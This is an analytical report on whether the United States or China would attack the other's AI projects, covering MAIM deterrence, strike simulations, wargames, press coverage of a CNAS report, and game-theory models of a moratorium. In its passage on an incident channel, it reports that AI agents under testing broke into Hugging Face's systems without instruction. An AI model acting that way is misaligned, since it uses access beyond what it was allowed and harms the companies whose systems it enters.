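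### What would trigger an attack

A threat works only if the rival knows roughly what would set it off. Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research as a red line. MIRI objects that this is nearly the last moment when anyone could react, and that a government could approach the line so gradually that no single step seemed to justify an attack. AI systems that get better at ordinary programming also get better at AI research, so normal commercial work would also move developers toward the line. Developers keep improving models after the main training has ended. They often cannot predict what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign government would know even less.

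MIRI also argues that part of the proposal is circular. *Superintelligence Strategy* says that the threat of sabotage would give governments leverage to demand inspections, but they may need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. A government could instead threaten something other than the hidden project, but its rival would have good reason to resist such blackmail.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, by most projections, an intelligence recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also argue that red lines need not be exact. American generals have said that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Delaney adds that NATO has no precise rule for shooting down Russian aircraft, but Russia would probably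 be bolder if it knew that NATO would never shoot them down.

These examples show that vague threats can work against acts that everyone recognises as hostile. AI research is different because companies do it every day for commercial reasons, and a government might not realise that its rival had begun to see that research as an attack. Repeated warnings and small acts of sabotage could make this clear, as Hendrycks and Khoja suggest, but a government could also mistake them for the start of something larger.

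MIRI would prefer earlier red lines, such as limits on making advanced chips or on gathering large numbers of them in one place. Outsiders could monitor factories and data centres much more easily than research. But such limits would hold back all advanced AI, including its benefits, so governments would have to want a halt. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that better monitoring could support earlier red lines, so this disagreement is partly about how much AI development to allow.

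In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold stresses that a rival's progress is hard to observe, so a sudden advance could catch other governments off guard. Hendrycks and Khoja agree, but attribute this danger to the race to superintelligence and not to MAIM. That is only partly convincing. Governments would fear hidden projects in any race, but one that expects sabotage has an extra reason to hide its work. If Debs and Monteiro are right about nuclear programmes, making attacks easier while projects stay hidden would also lead to more attacks on countries that were not doing what the attacker feared.

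### Whether governments would carry out the threat

Wildeford and Delaney consider the attacker's fear of retaliation the biggest problem. The United States said in its 2018 nuclear strategy that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war, particularly if they were unsure that sabotage would work. Training AI is also a normal activity today, unlike firing missiles at another country's data centres. In a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recalls the RAND commentary's argument that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

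Hendrycks and Khoja think that once governments understood superintelligence, they would come to see a bid for it as close to an act of war, and sabotage as self-defence. They point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. They also say that spying on rivals and preparing cyberattacks are already routine work for intelligence agencies.

This explains why a government might feel entitled to attack, but not why it would stop fearing the response. The claim that MAIM does not depend on retaliation refers to retaliation by the side making the threat. Wildeford and Delaney's objection concerns retaliation by the side whose project is hit. That objection still stands, and governments' restraint towards nuclear-armed rivals supports it.

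Threats of covert sabotage are easier to believe because Stuxnet damaged Iran's centrifuges without starting a war. But sabotage may achieve less. MIRI notes that developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier saved copy if something goes wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues think saboteurs could exploit how unpredictable training already is. Delaney suggests that China might not need to do much damage. If it planted hidden faults in American systems, or merely claimed it had, the United States might no longer trust those systems with military work.

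MIRI reports that players in two sets of strategy games about superintelligence often had the United States and China secretly sabotage each other. The sabotage slowed both countries' progress, but Abecassis had not seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes stopped AI development completely. The players had no more experience of such a conflict than anyone else, so the games mainly show what informed people find plausible.

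Theft could also remove the reason to attack. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very probably steal an American model if it wanted to, and so keep up without strikes. Hendrycks and colleagues already count theft as one of the milder steps in MAIM, which weakens this objection. Delaney mentions Russia as a country that might be readier to attack than China because its own AI industry is weak, as do Hendrycks and Khoja. Russia also has few AI projects that a rival could sabotage in return.

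### How long strikes would delay AI

A simulation published in July 2026 estimated how long the United States or China would take to recover from strikes on its AI hardware. It projects when each country would have enough "effective compute" (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) to train a superintelligent system, with and without an attack. More compute speeds up software progress in the simulation, because researchers can run more experiments. China starts with about 14 per cent of the world's AI compute and has 9 per cent by the time of the strikes.

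| Class of strike | What the attacker destroys | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | either the largest data centres or the chip factories | little delay from hitting data centres; nearly ten times as much at best from hitting factories, but mainly if the attack comes early |
| Medium | both | a delay not much longer at its peak, but one that holds up better for later attacks |
| Maximal | both, and then most new data centres as they open | the longest delay |

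No attack in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by more than three years in any of the simulation's scenarios. The simulation's broader estimate for kinetic strikes is a delay of one to five years.

Destroying existing data centres achieves little because each country keeps adding more chips than it did the year before. If a country that doubles its compute every year loses 90 per cent of it in an attack, but its planned deliveries continue, it has more than its old total after a year. After two years it has 3.1 times the old total, compared with 4 times without the attack. Destroying chip factories cuts off future deliveries, but by the time AI is close to superintelligence, most of the chips a project needs are already in place.

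The victim could also put its surviving chips to better use. The simulation includes a case where the government gives nine tenths of them to the leading company, which uses them only for AI research and development. If the company had a quarter of the country's compute before the attack and used 63 per cent of it for research and the rest to serve customers, its research would have used about 16 per cent of the national total. An attack that destroyed 90 per cent of the country's compute would leave the company with 9 per cent of the original total for research, a loss of less than half. An attack that destroyed half would leave it with 45 per cent, nearly three times as much research compute as before.

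In the simulation, concentrating compute this way almost cancels the effect of a medium strike. A lighter attack can even backfire. For example, if China blockaded Taiwan to slow American AI, the blockade might alarm the US government into giving the leading American company more compute than it would otherwise have had.

These results assume that the victim keeps racing whatever happens. Private investors might well refuse to pay for new data centres that an enemy could bomb, and the delay would then be longer unless the government paid instead. The simulation counts only damage to computing hardware, and it assumes that AI will greatly speed up software research. Data on Chinese compute are sparse. The simulation also assumes that an attacker could destroy a certain share of a country's compute, which would mean hitting at least several dozen sites in a nuclear power.

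China would find such an attack harder to carry out than the United States would. It would have more sites to hit and fewer forces able to reach them, and because it also relies on imported chips, destroying the factories that make them would slow its own projects. The results therefore count strongly against using strikes to prevent superintelligence indefinitely, but less against the proposal by Hendrycks and Khoja, who hope only to delay dangerous projects for some years while governments negotiate inspections. However, a government that had just lost its data centres to a foreign attack would probably be less willing to let the attacker's inspectors in.

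### When a delay is worth a war

In Fearon's model, a declining state attacks if the losses it would prevent are greater than what it gives up by fighting. As with strikes on nuclear programmes, a delay of T periods prevents only a share 1 − δᵀ of those losses, so the condition becomes

**δΔ(1 − δᵀ)/(1 − δ) > 1 − p + c.**

The table uses purely illustrative values of δ = 0.9, Δ = 0.3 and p = 0.6, with one period equal to a year.

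| Effect of the attack | Gain (left side) | Highest cost of war (c) at which attacking pays |
|---|---|---|
| one-year delay | 0.27 | none |
| two-year delay | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| three-year delay | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| permanent | 2.7 | 0.5 |

A three-year delay is worth 0.73, only about a quarter as much as stopping the project for good. If war would cost the declining state 0.4 per period, it would fight to stop the shift permanently but not to postpone it for three years. When c is above 0.3, the formula needs the same correction as Fearon's original condition, and the last column includes it.

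The delay could be worth more if the attacker used it to catch up, because its power would later fall by less. Catching up would be less likely if the attack also damaged the attacker's own chip supply, as a Chinese attack probably would. The model also treats every attack as a war that one side wins, which poorly describes a limited strike. A cyberattack that did little harm and provoked no retaliation might be worthwhile even for a delay of a few months. The calculation therefore fits the view that governments are much more likely to use covert sabotage than missiles.

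### Attacks on data centres in the Iran war

In 2026, Iran's war with the United States and Israel provided the first clear evidence of what happens when a state attacks large commercial data centres. On 1 March, the day after the war began, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, power failures and further damage from water used to put out fires.

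Amazon divides its data centres in the Emirates into three groups so that customers can keep working if one group fails. The attacks impaired two of the three, and many services went down, including some used by banks and payment companies. Amazon warned that recovery would take a long time and urged customers to move their work to other regions. How soon a business recovered therefore depended largely on whether it had copies of its data and software elsewhere.

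Cheap drones can evidently disable a modern data centre, as Hendrycks and colleagues assume. But Iran was already under heavy bombing and was not trying to stop an AI project, so its attack is weak evidence of whether China or the United States would strike the other's territory in peacetime. The data centres also provided ordinary cloud services, which are much easier to move to other buildings than the training of a very large AI model. A developer with a saved copy of the model could resume training, but it would first need another site with enough chips.

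### Vulnerability or resilience

The RAND commentary's most serious objection is that MAIM would be unstable. Each government would watch the other for ambiguous signs of danger, ready to attack if it thought it saw them. Rehman and colleagues warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They also pointed out that a country that reached superintelligence before being attacked might be able to prevent an attack.

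Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the race itself creates these dangers, and that clear warnings, inspections and isolated data centres would reduce them. They doubt that governments would accept inspections unless they faced a worse threat. They may be right, but their approach requires both governments to set up a system of threats without carrying them out while they are still negotiating inspections.

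Mazarr expects superintelligence to come gradually, through many small advances, and to arrive in some fields much earlier than in others, so that no country suddenly gains power over all the rest. He reports that Chinese experts don't currently see a decisive defeat approaching. If he is right, the fear that drives MAIM may never become strong enough to lead to war. He may be wrong if AI research accelerates itself, and a government would have to decide how to act before it knew whether he was right.

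Instead of MAIM, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also watch China's progress closely, avoid falling far behind, and protect its data centres by hiding, dispersing and hardening them. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making American AI more resilient, and it calls for new defences against weapons that a rival might develop with AI.

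Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres to stay vulnerable, while these RAND proposals would protect them, and both cite the Cold War. MAD left cities exposed but protected missiles, so neither side could gain by striking first. An AI project is like the missiles because it is a source of military power, and leaving it exposed would invite a first strike. Hendrycks and colleagues would answer that they aim to prevent this source of power from growing too strong, which is different from deterring its use.

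Moving data centres underground could also provoke a rival to attack before the work was finished. The promise not to attack is meant to prevent this, but it has a commitment problem too, because either government could break it if the other's lead began to look permanent.

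## Whether the United States or China would attack, 2025 to 2026

No state is known to have attacked another to stop it from building advanced AI, so researchers studying whether a government would do so have to rely on theory, historical comparisons, exercises and officials' statements. Estimates of how long strikes would delay a rival's AI do not show whether a government would order them.

### What researchers expect

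The revised version of Burdette and Demelash's RAND study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, still finds war unlikely and preserving a monopoly on AGI a more likely motive than preventing one. But it now compares the likelihood of preventive attacks instead of preventive wars. This matters because a government might order a limited strike in the hope that no war would follow.

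The ranking might be right because a state with AGI would have better weapons and better information. It would know what the technology can do, while a state that wants to prevent a rival's monopoly has to guess how much power it would lose before anyone has seen AGI at work. But the leader also has safer options than attacking, such as guarding its secrets, cutting off the rival's supply of chips or trying to stay ahead through faster research.

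The history of nuclear weapons only partly supports the ranking. Israel and the United States already had nuclear weapons when they carried out the attacks on Osirak, al-Kibar and Iran's enrichment plants (Israel has never admitted having them). They were defending a lead, but against countries without nuclear weapons. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its nuclear monopoly, and China today would be a far more dangerous target than the Soviet Union was then.

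The newsletter Import AI concluded from the RAND study that telling governments AI may become very powerful might make an attack more likely, because the risk depends on whether leaders believe it will. But leaders who hear nothing about this possibility until a crisis would have little time to think.

In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney is more pessimistic. He argues that other governments would much rather accept a rival's superintelligence than risk a nuclear war if the rival could guarantee that it would share the new wealth and leave them alone. No such guarantee exists, so they would have to depend on the rival's goodwill, and Delaney thinks a purely self-interested government might prefer to fight.

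This argument requires governments to expect that superintelligence would bring a decisive strategic advantage. One reader who had looked into the question put the chance below 10 per cent, while Delaney puts it above 50 per cent. Another reader expected superintelligence to look like a harmless commercial product from abroad, and its military uses to spread slowly, as those of computers did. These are informal comments, but the second raises a serious problem for Delaney's argument, because a government will not start a war over a loss of power that it does not foresee.

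Rendall and colleagues share some of these doubts and add that an attack might not work, since nobody knows whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's AI programme. They also describe ways in which an AI race could cause a war without anyone deciding to attack an AI project. One government might secretly break into another's military networks, and the victim could then enter a crisis without knowing that its weapons might fail. Fear of a disarming first strike could make leaders quick to attack, even if no such strike was possible. A weaker state that was falling behind might also automate the decision to launch its nuclear weapons, for which the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a partial precedent.

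### The comparison with the Cuban missile crisis

Rendall and colleagues think a nuclear-armed government might still take the risk, mainly because of the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962 American aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy considered bombing the sites but chose a naval blockade. The United States promised publicly not to invade Cuba and secretly to remove its own missiles from Turkey, and in return the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war between one in three and even.

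Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, thought the Soviet missiles in Cuba hardly changed the military balance, because the United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union. Kennedy risked nuclear war over them anyway, so another president might do the same to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. This is good evidence against the view that nuclear weapons rule out any confrontation over AI.

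But Kennedy started with a blockade, which gave both sides time to bargain. He could also photograph the missiles, demand their removal and check that ships had taken them away. A president who suspected a dangerous AI project might not be sure it existed, and could not easily confirm that it had stopped. This would make a confrontation harder to justify, but also harder to end by agreement.

### Exercises

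RAND has used its "Day After AGI" exercises to try to learn how officials might react. Participants advise an imaginary president during a crisis. The method is older than the current AI race. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes a similar exercise about a conflict with Iran. The organisers ran it six times with senior security officials and people from the telecommunications industry.

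Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on six runs of a scenario called "Two Moonshots". Participants first learned from American intelligence that China had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within twelve months. They then heard that a leading American company had passed a threshold it called AGI and wanted direct government support.

Many participants favoured investing more and relaxing energy regulations so that American companies could move faster. Some suggested giving the companies access to classified data. They disagreed more about China. Those who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's, while those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with the Chinese government.

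Participants who expected a large first-mover advantage called for a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing the government's normal procedures. Participants' views of that advantage also affected how seriously they considered measures that could make a crisis with China more dangerous. This agrees with the RAND study of preventive attack, in which beliefs about the technology also influence how much risk people will accept.

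In July 2026, members of two House of Representatives committees led the American side in CSIS's *Red Kraken* exercise. The scenario was a crisis over Taiwan in summer 2027, in which Chinese forces had effectively quarantined the island and appeared to be preparing cyberattacks. An AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played the Chinese side.

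We cannot estimate how likely an attack is from these exercises. Even if six independent runs of an exercise all ended without an attack, the chance of one in each run could still be as high as 39 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Runs of the same scenario are also not fully independent, because the same people wrote the script. Players know that nobody will die if they are wrong. "Two Moonshots" concerned advice to an American president, so it is no guide to what Chinese leaders would do. An AI agent trained on past operations may also be a poor guide to how Xi Jinping would react to something new.

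Exercises are better at showing where officials would disagree and what they would want to know. Girven writes of RAND's series that even experienced policymakers struggled when technical and political uncertainty combined. In "Two Moonshots", participants had to judge whether China's timetable was realistic and whether the American company had AGI. They wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether being first would bring a lasting advantage. A real president would need the same information before ordering an attack.

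### The CNAS report and its headlines

In late August 2026 CNAS published its report on AGI and the balance between the United States and China. The lead author, Jacob Stokes, had worked on national security in the Obama administration. Much of the press coverage described the report as a proposal to bomb Chinese data centres, but the passages quoted in that coverage are more cautious.

Stokes wrote that a "laggard state" whose rival was ahead in AGI might sabotage the rival's systems by infiltration or cyberattack, and he thought cyberattacks might not bring large-scale retaliation. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes him as calling attacks with missiles and bombs the final and "most dangerous" option. He recommended that the US government prepare for a possible attack, but did not recommend carrying one out. He asked it to study whether diplomatic,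 intelligence, cyber and military measures were feasible, including strikes before China had AGI. It would have to decide which sites to hit and with what weapons, and consider the risk of a general war.

At an online event on 3 September he said that, to prepare, the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should work out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. He wanted today's officials to learn how AI works and then consider what this means for policy, as officials in the early nuclear age had done with nuclear weapons.

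Several headlines did not distinguish studying an attack from recommending one. TechRadar's began with the word "Bomb". OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), a summary written by AI for a database of AI incidents, also presented the strikes as a proposal. China.com's headline, *鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), means roughly "'Utterly reckless': American think tank actually proposes 'military strikes' on Chinese data centres". Wilkins's headline, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (2026), kept the word "consider", but he began the article by joking that Stokes wanted to bomb the competition.

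Military staffs routinely study attacks that never happen, as the Joint Chiefs did with China in 1963. But the headlines had a real basis, and a president can order a strike more easily once officials have chosen targets and decided what evidence would justify it. William Hartung, an American arms analyst, said that striking Chinese data centres because of what they might do in future would be "the height of recklessness".

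*Military strikes on China's data centers?*, a reply in the Chinese Communist Party newspaper Global Times, called talk of force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It stressed that CNAS's founders included Kurt Campbell, who later worked in the White House, and warned that such ideas could become official policy. It also treated Stokes's remark about science and policy as a confession that he had always wanted to influence the government, and left out his comparison with nuclear weapons.

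The commentary noted that both countries have nuclear weapons but did not describe how China would respond to a strike. The commentary is not a government statement, but it shows how readers in Beijing might understand a think-tank study. Before 1914, German admirals used talk of a British surprise attack to argue for more ships. Chinese officials could similarly use the CNAS report to argue for hiding or hardening their data centres.

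### What the two governments say

President Trump talks about AI as a contest. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisting that the United States leads China and will stay ahead. His administration has also announced that it wants "global AI dominance". Neither Trump nor his administration threatens force in these statements. It is also not clear that Trump expects AGI to let one country dominate the other, because he has allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China. Rendall and colleagues take the repeated loosening of chip controls as a sign that the United States has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race.

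As the CNAS findings on Chinese developers suggested, there is less evidence that China's leaders see a race to AGI. Rendall and colleagues add that neither country has yet imposed the secrecy and controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote the AI researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story that China is racing for superintelligence was constructed "almost entirely" by people linked to the United States. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have an interest in exaggerating the threat from China if doing so wins them government support or lighter regulation.

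But Chinese leaders do want to lead in AI more generally. In a 2026 speech, Xi presented Beijing as the leader of a new global AI order, according to CSIS's *Tokenpolitik*. Beijing also accused Washington of "AI hegemonism" over possible American investigations into whether Chinese firms had trained their models on the answers of American ones. CSIS describes a competition to supply other countries with data centres, power plants and models, in which China offers cheaper chips and models that anyone can download.

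A government can want to win that competition without believing that the loser will be at the winner's mercy. If China's leaders expected AGI to be decisive, they would probably be more reluctant to let Chinese companies give away their best models. These releases are only indirect evidence, because Beijing might keep a more ambitious project secret, and companies that are behind have commercial reasons to release models freely. China's leaders could also change their minds. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if Washington keeps saying that a race is under way.

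The two governments have started to talk about AI. After a summit between Trump and Xi in September 2026, Axios reported that the United States had announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China's statement called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. The talks had not ended the rivalry over hardware, since Washington tightened its chip restrictions three days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November.

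An incident channel could prevent some dangerous misunderstandings. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to. If they had attacked a Chinese network, China might have blamed the US government, which would have needed a quick way to explain. But the channel would not help with the fear that drives preventive war, because a government that is honest about an accident may still be about to gain a decisive lead.

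### Restraint, resilience and a treaty

Some proposals would reduce that fear by having the leading state commit itself not to use a decisive advantage against others, but the other states would have to believe the commitment. Delaney suggests that AI might improve lie detection so much that leaders could prove they meant to keep a treaty. Or developers could build a superintelligent system that refused to help its own government disempower other nations. China would still have to trust an American lie detector, or confirm that the United States had not secretly trained a second, more obedient system.

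More openness about AI capabilities might help too, though Delaney admits that it could backfire if a government learned that its rival was further ahead than expected. In RAND's 2025 collection, Sarah Kreps argues that developing AGI faster could make the strategic balance more stable, while Miles Brundage warns that unrestrained competition risks disaster.

Frelinger and Mueller's "Rideout" strategy depends less on a rival's promises. Riding out a nuclear attack means absorbing it before responding, so a country that can do this doesn't need to fire first. Similarly, a country that could survive a rival's AGI would have less reason to stop the rival from building it. In the earlier example, where war does little damage, the declining state attacks if it thinks the rival's project has more than about a 19 per cent chance of success. If better defences halved the power it stood to lose, that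 threshold would rise to about 37 per cent.

This approach is practical if AGI would bring a large but limited advantage. It would fail if AGI gave its owner complete dominance, because no defence would then be good enough. The preparations might also look threatening, since many improvements in cyber defence require the same skills and AI systems as cyberattack.

Resilience would also support Mazarr's proposed mutual promise not to attack. Such a promise is easier to believe if an attack would achieve little, and a government that can survive falling behind is less likely to break it. But resilience takes years to build, and the promise would have to hold in the meantime.

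MIRI has gone further and drafted a treaty to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for now. It would limit the size of AI training and place large groups of chips under international monitoring. Article XII would let the parties act against dangerous development, with force as a last resort. Unlike under MAIM, where each government decides for itself which foreign projects to sabotage, the parties would agree in advance on what was forbidden and have inspectors to check.

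The treaty's article on force has the same weakness that Acheson saw in Baruch's demand for punishment without a veto. If the United States and China both supported the treaty, they could credibly threaten a smaller country that broke it, but if one of them broke it, the other would have to attack a nuclear-armed state or accept the breach. The treaty might still deter cheating if inspectors could detect it early, because the other side could then restart its own AI work instead of going to war.

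### When a moratorium is better than racing

Whether governments would want such a treaty depends on what they expect from a race. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) extends the prisoner's dilemma in RAND's earlier study to include risks that both countries share, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous AI. These shared risks could create conditions for cooperation.

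A simple example shows how that can happen. Suppose that each government gets 0 if both pause. If only one races, it gains 10 and the other loses 20. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so each can expect −5. Now add a chance r that racing ends in a catastrophe that costs both governments 100. The expected payoff becomes

**(1 − r) × ordinary payoff − 100r.**

The numbers are invented, and the table gives the payoff to one government.

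| Chance of catastrophe | Both pause | Race alone | Pause while the rival races | Both race | What the governments do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 10 | −20 | −5 | both race |
| 10% | 0 | −1 | −28 | −14.5 | both pause if they trust each other enough |
| 20% | 0 | −12 | −36 | −24 | both pause with much less trust |
| 10% if one races, 30% if both do | 0 | −1 | −28 | −33.5 | both pause |

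If there is no risk of catastrophe, a government does better to race whatever its rival does. Once the risk is above about 9 per cent, it no longer gains by racing while its rival pauses, so a moratorium can last if each side is confident that the other is keeping it. But a government that expects its rival to race will still race too. At a risk of 10 per cent, pausing is the better choice only if the government is more than 93 per cent sure that its rival will also pause, while at 20 per cent it needs to be only 50 per cent sure.

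In the bottom row, competition makes AI more dangerous, perhaps because both countries take less care over safety. If the risk is 10 per cent when one country races and above about 24 per cent when both do, a government does better by pausing even if its rival races. This result depends on both governments believing these figures, and a government that thinks the danger is exaggerated will behave as in the top row.

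Fear of the rival has the opposite effect. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Hendrycks and colleagues that officials might accept a "double-digit risk" of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind. If a government considered losing the race as bad as the catastrophe, at −100, and the risk of catastrophe was 20 per cent, the confidence it needed in its rival would rise from 50 to about 79 per cent. Inspections could provide some of that confidence, and resilience would reduce the amount needed by making defeat less terrible.

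This example leaves out the possibility of attacking a rival suspected of cheating. A moratorium could make such an attack more tempting, because a government that had stopped its own work would quickly fall behind a rival that cheated. It could also make an attack less tempting if inspectors gave that government enough warning to resume its work.
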